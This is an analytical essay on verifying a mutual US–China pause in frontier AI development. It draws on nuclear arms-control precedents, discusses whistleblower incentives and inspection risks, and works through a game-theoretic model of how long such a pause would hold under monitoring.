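Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in more than 50 years. Treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and banned interference with them. An AI agreement could similarly forbid either country to disguise its data centres. But compliance would be harder to check than with missile silos, which have one use, because the same chips can serve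 customers and run forbidden experiments.

### What is hard to see

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to find out which of their ideas were good.

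Existing models could do some of this research. A secret project now needs skilled people, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter at the frontier. Governments can watch a group of that size, and some of its members might reveal the project. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a good model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, and expects the problem to get worse once AI can do research well.

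Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best hope of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme could offer whistleblowers money and their families asylum. A Chinese researcher would still take a much greater risk than an American one. The Soviet Union also kept a large germ-weapons programme secret for years before someone defected.

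### When inspection is a threat

Inspections can also make a country less safe, because the information it must reveal to show that it is complying may help a rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

Inspectors in an AI data centre might learn how to sabotage it, or steal a model or a training method. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may be using the same chips. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI sites away from sensitive military equipment. They also propose a neutral data centre, meant to let each side check results without seeing the other's secrets, but that centre would be an excellent target for spies.

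The United States may have more to lose from openness, because its companies have more that China would want to copy. China could reasonably fear that a list of its data centres would also serve as a list of targets, especially while some American strategists recommend sabotaging rival AI projects. Verification that relies on satellites and public model releases avoids most of these problems, but it reveals much less.

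### The agreement as a game

The response window is the time a restrained country has to detect a rival's secret advance and answer it. Gan uses it to work out when two countries would keep a mutual pause. In Gan's model, each government either keeps its promise or secretly resumes development, and gets one of four payoffs.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
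| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the rival cheats | 0.6 |

In the example, each government values survival at 1. Strategic control is worth 4, which the two split equally unless one gets ahead and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a government's payoff and developing subtracts 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each government, and successful cheating is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

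Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides race. Monitoring changes the choice because a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme. That threat is credible, since racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays only 0.6. A cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of detection in time, a country does at least as well by keeping its promise when

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5.

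A state that cheats on a slowdown loses on average if its chance of failing, p, is 32% or more, because it gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

Each country also has to gain more from the pause than it loses by monitoring it. At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, the catch-up time Gan assumes. For a 32% chance of detecting a violation within that window, monitors must take no more than 31 months on average to find an ongoing one. In the example, this monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. A mutual pause instead of a race raises it by 1.5, so both countries would agree to the monitoring.

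However, with a 32% chance of detection, cheating would succeed 68% of the time. Governments might insist on better odds, because they have more reason to fear a successful violation than a model of average payoffs allows for. To raise the chance of detection to 90%, they would need about six times as much monitoring at the start, which is about three and a half times the most either government would pay for in the example.

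### Why the agreement weakens

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause but don't use them to build stronger models. The gap between their models stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more compute and closes it faster. Keeping the same 32% chance of detection then costs more because monitors have to work faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (limit 1.5)? |
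|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time is just under seven months. After that, the cost exceeds the agreement's value, even if nobody has cheated and the American lead looks unchanged.

Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way.

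| Change to the example | Mutual pause holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can check it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower does more of its own research and can catch up in 9.1 months | 8.0 |

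Cheaper monitoring helps the most. With it, a planned 36-month pause holds until too little time remains for a secret advance to succeed. Shared safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the value of an intact pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both sides are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The research also benefits China directly, which a plain limit on training doesn't.

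The last row is closest to the earlier estimate that Chinese research would take about nine months to catch up. On that estimate, the pause would hold for only eight months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about two years. The pause would also last longer if China depended on Huawei's output, because its compute would then grow much more slowly than the fourfold a year that Gan assumes for the follower.

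### How far to trust the dates

Gan says the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence, so the dates illustrate a mechanism and don't forecast when a treaty would fail. If control were valued at 8 instead of 4, the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 50%, and the pause would hold for only about 11 months.

With the risks from Gan's fuller model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let cheating go unanswered than restart. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it at first. After about six months, safety research done during the pause makes the threat to restart believable, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost at once.

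Gan also assumes that China always has 12 months to respond to American cheating, but American compute would grow during a pause too. If China's window shrinks as American compute grows, and a year of secret American progress at full speed is decisive, the agreement lasts only 12.4 months. American politicians mostly worry about Chinese cheating, but Beijing would have at least as much reason to worry about cheating by a rival with seven times its compute.

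Even when both countries would be better off pausing and can monitor each other well, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, as in any trust dilemma. The governments would still have to persuade each other that they meant to comply. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. In practice, an ambiguous satellite image could lead one country to restart even though the other had complied.

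Gan probably makes the agreement look too fragile by assuming that a follower gains a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating for 36 months would still reach the final stage first after restarting, because it has so much more research capacity. If the decisive advantage comes from reaching that stage first, a Chinese violation would matter much less.

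### A five-year pause

Plan A includes a five-year pause, and none of the dates in Gan's main example comes close to 60 months. Letting other developers catch up, as Plan A would, also shortens the response window. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Plan A's chip tracking could make up for some of this. Gan assumes that a cheating state secretly uses its whole research programme, but under Plan A it would have only the chips inspectors had missed. If monitors tracked 98.5% of today's chips and all the rest were in China, a secret project would have about an eighth of China's present compute. By Gan's simple formula, it would need about 19 months to catch up instead of 12, if research speed rises with the square root of compute. If every new chip went to a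 supervised site, the hidden stock would also stop growing, and the response window would shrink much more slowly.

The time left to respond would still shrink, because better methods let a hidden project do more with the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for dangerous models to fall over time, until the sites that could train them are too small to find. Governments could therefore agree to a shorter pause and renew it only if their monitoring had kept up. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens each year, or an earlier restart date. Either would be easier to negotiate at the start of the pause than in its third year, when one side might already suspect the other.
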